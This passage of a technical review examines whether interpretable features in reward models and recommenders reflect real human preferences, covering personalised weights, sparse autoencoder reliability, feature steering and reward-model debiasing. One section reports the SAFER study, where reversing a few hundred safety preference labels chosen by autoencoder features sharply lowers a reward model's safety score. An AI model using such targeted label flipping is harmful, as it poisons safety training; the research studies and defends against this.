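This is the best evidence here that a named feature captures a lasting difference between real people. The gain is small and may be slightly overstated, because Movva and colleagues seem to have picked the most variable feature using some of the same annotators. But the prose feature stood out so clearly from the others that this probably made little difference.

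### How both results could be right

The two experiments differ in nearly every respect except the dataset:

| | Eldagla and colleagues | Movva and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Features | Directions in a reward model's 4,096 coordinates | 32 features of text embeddings |
| What varies between people | A whole direction | One named weight |
| Annotators | 200, with a median of 225 comparisons | The more active half |
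| Held-out data | Turns | Whole conversations |
| Measure | Accuracy | AUC |
| Gain from personal part | −0.0007 ± 0.0019 | Up to 1.1% |

Holding out turns lets parts of the same conversation appear in both training and test data. This should make personal weights look better, but they were the ones that failed, so the train-test split cannot explain the disagreement.

The number of things to estimate is a more promising explanation. The fraction $\omega$ shows how hard it is to learn a personal weight from a few votes. A comparison in which the feature differs by one standard deviation contributes information of at most 1/4, so 16 of them leave a sampling variance of about 0.25. If the feature differs by two standard deviations in every pair, the variance is a quarter of that. The best estimate should then keep the following share of an annotator's apparent departure from the average:

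| Spread of the weight between people | 16 typical comparisons | 16 comparisons with twice the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.42 (prose) | 41% | 74% |
| 0.22 (sustainability) | 16% | 44% |
| 0.07 (outdoor activities) | 2% | 7% |

For most features, nearly everything that seems personal in a short record is noise. Movva and colleagues adjusted only the feature on which people differ most, using a penalty that matched its spread. When they had few conversations, they got better results by choosing ones with large values of that feature, as the last column would suggest.

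Reward Basis Decomposition applies the same penalty to departures in every direction and must also estimate from the same votes where people differ. A light penalty leaves in noise from many directions, while a heavy one removes the taste for prose along with the noise. A real difference in one feature could therefore go undetected at every penalty setting.

Accuracy and AUC also measure different things. Suppose the general weights give a list a 75% chance of being chosen over prose, and an annotator's own weight lowers this to 60%. Both models predict that she will choose the list, so accuracy stays the same, but AUC can improve because her choice now ranks as less certain than others. This is probably not the whole explanation, because if scores are normally distributed with equal spread, an AUC gain of 1.1% at this level goes with an accuracy gain of about 0.006, three times the error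 margin on Eldagla and colleagues' figure.

Finally, the baselines differ because Movva and colleagues' features describe only the responses, while a reward model also takes the prompt as input, and the prompt may already reveal something about who is asking.

There is less to reconcile on PRISM because its designers told the chatbots to keep answers under 50 words, which leaves little room to choose between lists and prose.

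Researchers could settle much of this by adding the contrast between prose and lists to $V$ as a fixed column and estimating each annotator's weight on it with a penalty that matches its spread. If the personal part then improved prediction, Reward Basis Decomposition had missed a real difference that the reward model's vectors contain. If it did not, the difference may be hard to read from those vectors, or the prompt may already account for it.

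### Experts for kinds of question

Other researchers divide a reward model into several scorers, or experts, and study what each one represents. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, start from a design by Shen and colleagues in which a router weights the experts according to the prompt. In the usual form of this design, the router weights the experts almost equally and they behave alike. Wang and colleagues add three training penalties. One favours using few experts for each prompt, another keeps all the experts in use, and a third discourages experts from agreeing on which response is better.

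They tested this on Reddit questions from four areas (academic, professional, cooking and fiction), without giving the model the areas. They then trained it on a large mixture of preference data, froze the experts, and let the router adapt to a new criterion, such as humour or scientific rigour, from 50 examples:

| | Usual training | With penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on Reddit questions | 72.9% | 70.2% |
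| Expert's top prompts that belong to its main area | 60.8% | 84.8% |
| Expert's lead over the average expert in that area | −0.4 points | 5.6 points |
| Accuracy on new criteria after adaptation | 53.5% | 72.1% |
| Gain from adaptation | 9.6 points | 25.8 points |

The 60.8% is only limited evidence of specialisation, because 41% of the test questions are academic and an expert with random prompts would score about 41%. The 84.8% shows clear specialisation. Wang and colleagues also changed the router's weights directly in a model trained on 40 criteria. Giving full weight to the expert associated with a criterion corrected more than 60% of the choices that the model got wrong without that expert, so the experts' labels have some causal support.

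The gain from adaptation depends on the training data. When Wang and colleagues trained on LMArena instead, the version with penalties reached 79.2% after adaptation, compared with 78.7% for the usual version and 80.0% for a simple ensemble of 20 reward models.

As in Shen and colleagues' model, the router receives no information about who is choosing, so these experts specialize in kinds of questions, such as cooking questions, rather than representing groups of people.

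Wang and colleagues tested adaptation to individual users, but the five users were simulated, each as a weighted mixture of ten reward models. Adaptation raised their model's score from 91.6% to 94.1%, but the usual version scored 93.5% without adaptation, so most of the 2.5-point gain made up for a weaker start. Nobody has yet shown that such experts predict how real annotators differ.

### A taste or a shortcut

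Even if a method finds a group of annotators whose votes it can predict, those votes may follow a simple rule that saves effort, such as choosing whichever answer has a list. The rule would be stable, differ between people, and predict held-out votes very well, so none of the tests described so far would distinguish it from a taste.

In health economics surveys that ask patients to choose between treatments, some respondents always pick the option that is best on one attribute, a pattern called attribute dominance. A respondent who always picks the safest drug may care about safety above all, or may have stopped reading about the other attributes. Researchers often include internal-validity tests, extra questions that check whether a respondent's choices are logical and consistent and involve trade-offs.

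In *Strong Preferences or Simplifying Heuristics?*, MacDonald, Gonzalez Sepulveda and colleagues (2025) gave 201 people twelve ordinary choices and two such tests, and asked those who failed a test to explain why. Of the 34 people who failed, between 38% and 42% gave reasons other than ignoring an attribute or using a shortcut. Discarding all 34 would therefore have removed some people who had answered thoughtfully.

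MacDonald and colleagues fitted a latent class model with four classes, which separated people whose choices followed a single attribute from those who made trade-offs. In the class that made trade-offs, the weights on two attributes differed significantly from those in a model with one class for everyone. Shortcuts such as relying on a single attribute can therefore bias estimates for a whole population even if only some people use them.

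The number of dominated choices is a poor guide by itself. In the study, the probability that a person belonged to a dominance class reached 50% at 8 to 10 dominated choices out of 12, depending on the attribute. The train example shows why no fixed limit works well. A price-sensitive traveller weighs price against time on each trip and takes the cheaper, slower train 73% of the time. Over twelve identical choices, she has a 2% chance of taking it every time and a 33% chance of taking it at least ten times. A limit of ten would misclassify a third of such travellers as looking only at price.

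Johnson, one of the study's co-authors, has disputed that shortcuts violate McFadden's random utility model, arguing that McFadden's random term left the usual conventions about utility unchanged. *Self-stigmatization and treatment preferences*, a choice experiment on depression medication, kept respondents who showed attribute dominance because it can be a valid expression of preference. Whether a respondent has a strong preference or is taking a shortcut may not matter for forecasting the next choice among similar options, but it matters when the options change. A patient who truly puts safety first will accept a slightly riskier drug if the benefit is large enough, whereas a patient who has read only the safety row will not.

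The same test would suit the annotators who like lists. Researchers could show them one answer as a list and as prose, then gradually add errors to the list. An annotator with a taste for lists should switch to prose at some point, and that point measures how much accuracy she will give up for the format she likes. Someone who votes for lists without reading will never switch. Ordinary preference data contain few pairs in which the list has more errors than the prose, so a personal weight on lists could come from either kind of annotator. Researchers could fit a class for each kind, as MacDonald and colleagues did for patients, and ask a few people in each class to explain their votes.

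## Whether features are reproducible and whether the model uses them

When an analyst extracts a feature from a learned model, another analyst might extract a different direction under the same name. Changing the feature might also have no effect on the model's predictions, or change them in ways the name doesn't suggest. Price in a choice study has neither problem. The analyst puts price into the model, so a second analyst with the same survey would also have a coefficient for it, and raising an option's price in the fitted model lowers its predicted share by exactly as much as the coefficient implies.

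### One concept, two generators

A concept direction comes from example texts, and a language model usually writes them. Eldagla and colleagues tested how much the choice of that language model matters. They gave identical prompts to two models, asking for pairs of responses high and low in each of six concepts, and computed the directions inside the same reward model. They also split each generator's pairs in half and compared the two halves, to see how much disagreement sampling noise alone would cause:

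| Concept | Cosine between generators | Cosine between halves, for each generator |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | −0.248 | 0.850 and 0.945 |
| Confidence | 0.758 | 0.972 and 0.952 |
| Fluency | 0.775 | 0.971 and 0.942 |
| Diversity | 0.831 | 0.956 and 0.986 |
| Formatting | 0.930 | 0.990 and 0.981 |
| Creativity | 0.953 | 0.961 and 0.981 |
| Mean | 0.667 | about 0.95 |

If the generators differed only by noise, the first column would be about as high as the second, and for creativity it nearly is. For repetition, the two directions are partly opposed, although both sets of texts looked correct on inspection. An analyst with only one generator would have seen the high agreement between halves and trusted the direction.

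The direction also reflects patterns specific to how one generator writes repetitive text, and these may be enough to reverse it. A split-half check cannot reveal this because both halves contain the same patterns.

The disagreement is large compared with the results that depend on it. The population direction for Community Alignment had a cosine of at most 0.08 with each of eleven concepts, though seven of these cosines were larger than random directions would normally produce. When Eldagla and colleagues used the second generator's texts, the concepts kept their order, but diversity no longer passed the test. The cosine with repetition was −0.04, and its sign is doubtful. They recommend reporting which model wrote the texts, or averaging the direction over several generators.

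### Different directions, nearly the same scores

The population direction's reproducibility depends on what changes between fits. When only the random starting values changed, the fitted directions had an average cosine of 0.9999, provided that training ran for long enough. When the division into training and test data changed, the average was 0.86. When Eldagla and colleagues divided 941 annotators into two groups and fitted a direction to each, the cosine was only 0.37.

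The two groups' directions nevertheless behaved almost identically. Their scores for held-out pairs correlated at 0.92, and the first group's direction predicted the second group's choices with 67.0% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the second group's own direction.

This can happen because a score depends only on the ways in which responses actually vary. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the response vectors, the correlation between the scores from directions $a$ and $b$ is

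$$\frac{a^{\top}\Sigma b}{\sqrt{(a^{\top}\Sigma a)(b^{\top}\Sigma b)}}$$

Suppose the vectors have two uncorrelated coordinates, and the standard deviation of responses is ten times as large along the first as along the second. The directions (1, 2) and (1, −2) have a cosine of −0.6, but their scores have a correlation of 96/104, or about 0.92. The data barely determine a direction's second coordinate, so it can differ greatly between two fits that make almost the same predictions.

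A list of features can therefore change even when the preferences it describes stay the same. Eldagla and colleagues compared the population direction with the pretrained reward model's own direction. On Community Alignment, the cosine between the two directions was 0.05, while the correlation between their scores was 0.75. The lists of each direction's 50 strongest sparse autoencoder features had about two features in common. The directions differ in accuracy, so they are not interchangeable, but two analysts with one list each would seem to be describing unrelated tastes. Comparing directions by the correlation of their scores would be fairer than comparing them by cosine or top features.

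### Autoencoders that barely learn their directions

A sparse autoencoder needs no example texts, so it avoids the problem with the generator. But its directions depend on training, and *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* raises doubts about whether training finds the right ones. In the more realistic version of its simulation with planted features, some features are common and others rare. All four kinds of autoencoder explained 71% of the variance in the vectors, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were common ones, so the dictionary could easily miss a taste that matters in few choices, such as a traveller's need for step-free access.

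The researchers then turned to real language models, where nobody knows the true features. They compared ordinary autoencoders with versions whose directions started at random and had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their starting values:

| Measure | Fully trained | Directions kept near random |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of a language model in predicting, from a feature's description, which texts activate it | 0.90 | 0.87 |
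| Accuracy in classifying texts by topic, sentiment and the like from a single feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Success at changing one fact in a model's answer without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Guessing would score 0.5 on the second and third measures. On the third, some features in a dictionary of tens of thousands will match a given topic by chance. So a feature's sensible name and accurate predictions of a property may have little to do with what the autoencoder learned.

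However, the "near random" autoencoders could still learn a good deal. A direction can keep a cosine of 0.8 with its random start and still have a cosine of about 0.6 with some true feature, which practically never happens by chance in a space of 2,304 coordinates. Stricter controls did worse on some measures. With completely fixed directions, the variance explained fell to 0.58 and the fact-changing score to between 0.57 and 0.62. With the encoder's weights fixed instead, which largely determine the texts that activate each feature, only about 30% of the features had descriptions with an accuracy above 0.7.

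The researchers present their results as a criticism of how people evaluate sparse autoencoders, not of the method itself. An autoencoder that clearly beat all their controls would provide better evidence of real features, as the trained directions did in Kozaczuk and colleagues' tests on all but the smallest user embeddings.

### Features that cancel each other out

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* explains mathematically why even an ideal autoencoder can fail to recover a model's features. It assumes that the model stores more features than it has coordinates, so some of their directions must overlap. In one of its examples, a model stores three features in two coordinates, with the second and third pointing in opposite directions. If the features are politeness, humour and formality, a response with 0.5 of politeness, 1.0 of humour and 0.8 of formality has the vector (0.5, 0.2),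 because the formality cancels 0.8 of the humour. The autoencoder recovers 0.5 of politeness, 0.2 of humour and no formality, so humour, the response's strongest feature, appears weaker than politeness.

No other method could do better from that vector, because a response with only 0.2 of humour and no formality produces the same vector. The later layers of the model also receive only this vector, so although the autoencoder misdescribes the response, it correctly describes what the model can still use.

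In a second example, three directions are spread evenly around a circle and the activations are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. Equal amounts of all three directions cancel, so activations of 0.4, 0.2 and 0 would give the same vector. The autoencoder outputs activations of 0.3, 0 and 0, and this time it misses a feature that the model could use.

Cancellation cannot occur when only one feature is active at a time, which is why the theory predicts full recovery only for extremely sparse features. As a remedy, the researchers give more weight in training to the coordinates that seem to mix fewer features. On a small language model, this raised the accuracy of feature descriptions by an average of 3.8 percentage points. But near-random autoencoders score almost as well as trained ones on this measure, so the gain is weak evidence of better recovery.

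### How to intervene on a feature

Even a reproducible feature may play no part in the model's predictions. To find out, a researcher changes the feature inside the model and keeps the input the same:

1. She runs the model up to the chosen layer and records its vector $h$.
2. She computes the feature activations $f$ with the encoder.
3. She replaces one activation $f_i$ with a new value $f_i^{*}$.
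4. She puts the changed vector back and runs the remaining layers.
5. She compares the new choice probabilities with the old ones.

The changed vector is

$$h' = h + (f_i^{*} - f_i)\,d_i$$

Some researchers instead put the whole reconstruction back into the model. They then need to compare the results with those from an unchanged reconstruction, or they would count the autoencoder's errors as effects of the feature.

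The ticket recommender shows what to look for. Its item vectors contain the fare and the journey time, and a price-sensitive traveller has the embedding (−0.2, −0.1). The researcher adds 0.15 times a direction labelled "tolerance of high fares":

| Direction | Chance of taking the fast train | Chance of taking a train ten minutes faster at the same fare |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 27% | 73% |
| (1, 0) | 62% | 73% |
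| (1, −0.2) | 69% | 79% |

Only the second row fits the label. The direction in the third row also makes the traveller more impatient, but a researcher who looked only at the fast train might still count it as a success. Adding a random direction of the same length is a useful control, since any large enough change will disturb the predictions.

### Film genres in a recommender

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Sequential Recommendation Models*, Klenitskiy, Vasilev and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of test on recommenders that predict a user's next film or song. They trained a small transformer on MovieLens viewing histories without genre labels, then trained an autoencoder with 2,048 features on the output of the transformer's first layer. For each genre, they picked the feature whose activation correlated best with that genre. The correlations ranged from 0.29 for crime to 0.71 for horror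 and averaged 0.44, compared with 0.20 for the best single coordinates of the original layer.

They then set each of the action, children's, fantasy, science fiction and western features in turn to values between −10 and 10 at the last step of each user's history, and counted the genres in the ten recommended films. For every feature, the share of the matching genre rose steadily with the value, from almost nothing at large negative values to, in some cases, nearly the whole list at large positive ones. The recommender's predictions therefore depend on these features.

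The side effects mostly make sense. Raising the children's feature reduced drama, thrillers and crime, and raising the fantasy feature also increased adventure films. Raising the western feature increased only westerns. One user's list was mainly action films and thrillers before the science fiction feature was set to 5. Afterward, every recommended film was science fiction, but many were also action films or thrillers, so the user's other interests still had an effect.

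Accuracy also fell. Klenitskiy and colleagues measured how high the recommendations ranked the film a user watched next, and how much of the catalogue they covered. For activation values between −2 and 2, both measures usually fell by less than 10%, but beyond 5 in either direction they could fall sharply. A value of 5 is higher than almost any in the data, and negative activations never occur naturally. The largest effects therefore show how the recommender responds to vectors it would not normally produce. Replacing the layer with an unchanged reconstruction reduced accuracy by only about 2%, so the autoencoder's errors account for little of the loss.

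Klenitskiy and colleagues also steered the recommender with linear probes, which had access to the genre labels. The probes tracked genres much better than the features did, with an average correlation of 0.70, but controlled the recommendations only about as well. They gave better control for children's films and worse control for westerns.

### Clear features that do not steer

Spišák, Peška and colleagues (2026), in *From Knots to Knobs*, found a sharper version of this gap. They worked with two recommenders that compress a user's whole history into one vector and expand it into scores for every film. ELSA is linear, and MultVAE is a deeper network that represents each user by a probability distribution. Spišák and colleagues inserted a sparse autoencoder in the middle, named its features using tags written by MovieLens users, and steered with

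$$\tilde{z} = (1-\alpha)\,\bar{z} + \alpha\, e_j$$

Here $\bar{z}$ contains the user's activations, rescaled to sum to one, and $e_j$ is 1 for the chosen feature and 0 for the others. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the change adds a tenth of the total to the chosen feature and shrinks everything else by a tenth.

They tried two ways of choosing a feature for each tag, taking either the one that most represents the tag or the one whose activity is most unique to it. In ELSA, mild steering with either choice brought more films with the intended tag into the list while keeping it relevant, and the representative features worked better. In MultVAE, the representative features failed completely because many tags shared the same one. The unique features worked to some extent, but less well than in ELSA.

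Yet MultVAE's features had looked the most selective before the intervention. Its tags were concentrated on fewer features, relative to their average spread, than ELSA's. The relevance results also somewhat overstate how well the method would work in practice, because Spišák and colleagues steered each user towards the tag that most distinguished her held-out films from those the recommender had seen. A real service would not know that tag.

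The autoencoder itself also made recommendations less accurate. With 32 active features, ELSA kept 95% of its original success at finding held-out films among its top 20 recommendations. With 8 active features, it kept 87% of its original score on a measure that also takes account of the order of the recommendations. MultVAE's vectors were harder to rebuild without losing accuracy.

Language models show the same weak link between readable features and effective ones. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 autoencoders on three models. They measured how well language models could describe each autoencoder's features and how well those features steered generated text. The rank correlation between the two (Kendall's tau) was 0.30. If there were no ties, the autoencoder with clearer features was also better at steering in about 65% of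 pairs, compared with 50% by chance. When the researchers kept only the features that most changed the model's confidence in its next word, steering improved considerably, but its correlation with clarity disappeared.

A feature's description is based on what activates it, but its effect on predictions depends on how later layers use it. The description therefore cannot replace intervening on the feature.

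### SAFER: reversing votes instead of features

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, used features from a reward model to alter its training data. They trained reward models with one and three billion parameters on about 102,000 safety preference pairs and fitted an autoencoder to their internal vectors. They looked for features whose activity differed greatly between preferred and rejected responses, and GPT-4o rated how relevant each one was to safety. They kept 32 features and used them to score how strongly each pair favoured safe behaviour. They then reversed the preference labels on the highest-scoring pairs and trained new reward models.

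For the larger model, the scores on tests of safety and ordinary conversation were:

| Votes reversed | Safety | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9% | 89.1% |
| 5% at random | 93.9% | 84.6% |
| 5% with the largest gaps in reward | 81.1% | 54.5% |
| 5% chosen by safety features | 75.1% | 90.5% |

Reversing just 0.5% of the votes, or about 500 pairs, lowered the safety score to 86.9%. In the opposite test, removing the 4% of pairs that scored lowest raised the safety score to 96.5%, while removing a random 4% left it at 94.3%.

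The features clearly pick out votes from which a reward model learns about safety, with little effect on conversation. But nobody changed a feature inside a trained model. The new reward models were trained on altered votes, as in the LMArena experiment by Movva and colleagues, and may represent safety differently. Neither baseline selected pairs by subject, so an ordinary text classifier for refusals of harmful requests might have worked as well without access to the model's internals. A direct test would be to suppress the 32 features in the original model and check whether it stops preferring safe responses.

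### Removing biases from a reward model

In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) intervened inside trained reward models to remove the influence of five properties: length, number of paragraphs, word overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. They used 500 examples to find the neurons whose activations correlated most strongly with each property, then fixed those neurons at their median values when scoring new responses. The chosen neurons therefore have the same activations for two responses that differ in length, so any remaining effect of length must come through other parts of the model.

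They applied this to GRM, with two billion parameters, and FsfairX, with seven billion. Each cell gives the value before and after the intervention:

| | GRM | FsfairX |
|---|---|---|
| Share of neurons fixed | 1.7% | 0.085% |
| Accuracy when the better response is shorter | 89.3% / 89.4% | 77.9% / 78.0% |
| Accuracy when it has fewer paragraphs | 90.7% / 89.6% | 75.6% / 74.9% |
| Accuracy when it has fewer exclamation marks | 85.6% / 85.6% | 71.1% / 72.2% |
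| Accuracy when the worse response has the more attractive style | 45.7% / 47.6% | 49.8% / 49.0% |
| Cases in which the model's favourite of five responses is longer than its least favourite | 54.9% / 51.7% | 63.2% / 63.4% |

Most of these effects are small. The first gain in accuracy is about one more correct answer in 1,200. Both models also became worse at choosing the better response when it had fewer paragraphs, the opposite of what Shinoda and colleagues intended. In their opening example, FsfairX first scores a well-formatted false answer above a plain correct one, then reverses the order. In Bradley–Terry terms, the false answer's chance of winning falls from 50.4% to 48.4%, so the two answers are nearly tied both times.

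Subtracting a length penalty from GRM's score has a stronger effect than the change to neurons but is much cruder. It raised accuracy against attractively styled wrong answers to 51.3%, but the higher-scoring response was then the longer one in only 25.7% of cases. When the better response had the more attractive style, the penalty lowered accuracy from 86.7% to 84.0%, while the change to neurons lowered it to 86.2%.

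Shinoda and colleagues also trained chatbots on preferences from the edited reward models. In three of four combinations, the chatbot's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo was 1.5 to 2.7 percentage points higher than that of a chatbot trained with the unedited model. In the fourth, it was slightly lower. Two of the gains came with FsfairX, but editing had hardly changed that model's reliance on the five properties, so removing bias may not have caused the gains.

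These small effects do not show that the reward models ignore length. The neurons that correlate with length may not be the ones through which length affects the score, and length may also affect it in other ways. The same neurons may also carry information about something useful, such as detail.

### Why use by the model is not a weight in people

If intervening on a feature changes the predicted choice in the expected direction, by the expected amount and without side effects, the researcher knows that the model uses the feature. People may still not care about the corresponding attribute in the same way.

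Evidence that a model uses a feature does not by itself show that people value what the feature represents. Bias in reward models is the clearest example. Developers try to remove the influence of exclamation marks because they believe a reward model can rely on them more than careful readers would. An intervention that sharply reduced this influence would show that the model had used exclamation marks, but not that readers value them. Likewise, showing that a model uses a science fiction feature to predict viewers' choices would not by itself establish that viewers like science fiction.

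A recommender can also use a feature that has been mislabelled. In the earlier example of the two stations, where travellers differ only in the fares they face, a recommender could learn a direction that separates the two groups. Moving a traveller from the first station along that direction would raise her predicted chance of taking the fast train from 27% to 62%, as one would expect from a change in price sensitivity. The recommender would be using the direction, but the label "price-tolerant" would be wrong because the two groups are equally sensitive to price.

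The size of an intervention does not correspond to a strength of human preference either. An engineer chooses to set the science fiction feature to 2, and the resulting share of science fiction does not measure how much recency or quality a viewer would give up to watch it. None of these four studies compared the effect of changing a feature with people's response to a matching change in the attribute.

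The ticket recommender could provide that comparison. Suppose the researcher raises the fares in the input by one euro, and the fare feature rises by 0.5. She then restores the old fares and raises only the feature by 0.5, for the more expensive train. The predicted share of price-sensitive travellers who take that train falls from 27% to 23%. When the railway actually raises that fare by one euro for a random selection of these travellers, the share falls only to 25%. The recommender uses the fare feature as its name implies, but it gives the fare about twice as much weight as the travellers do.
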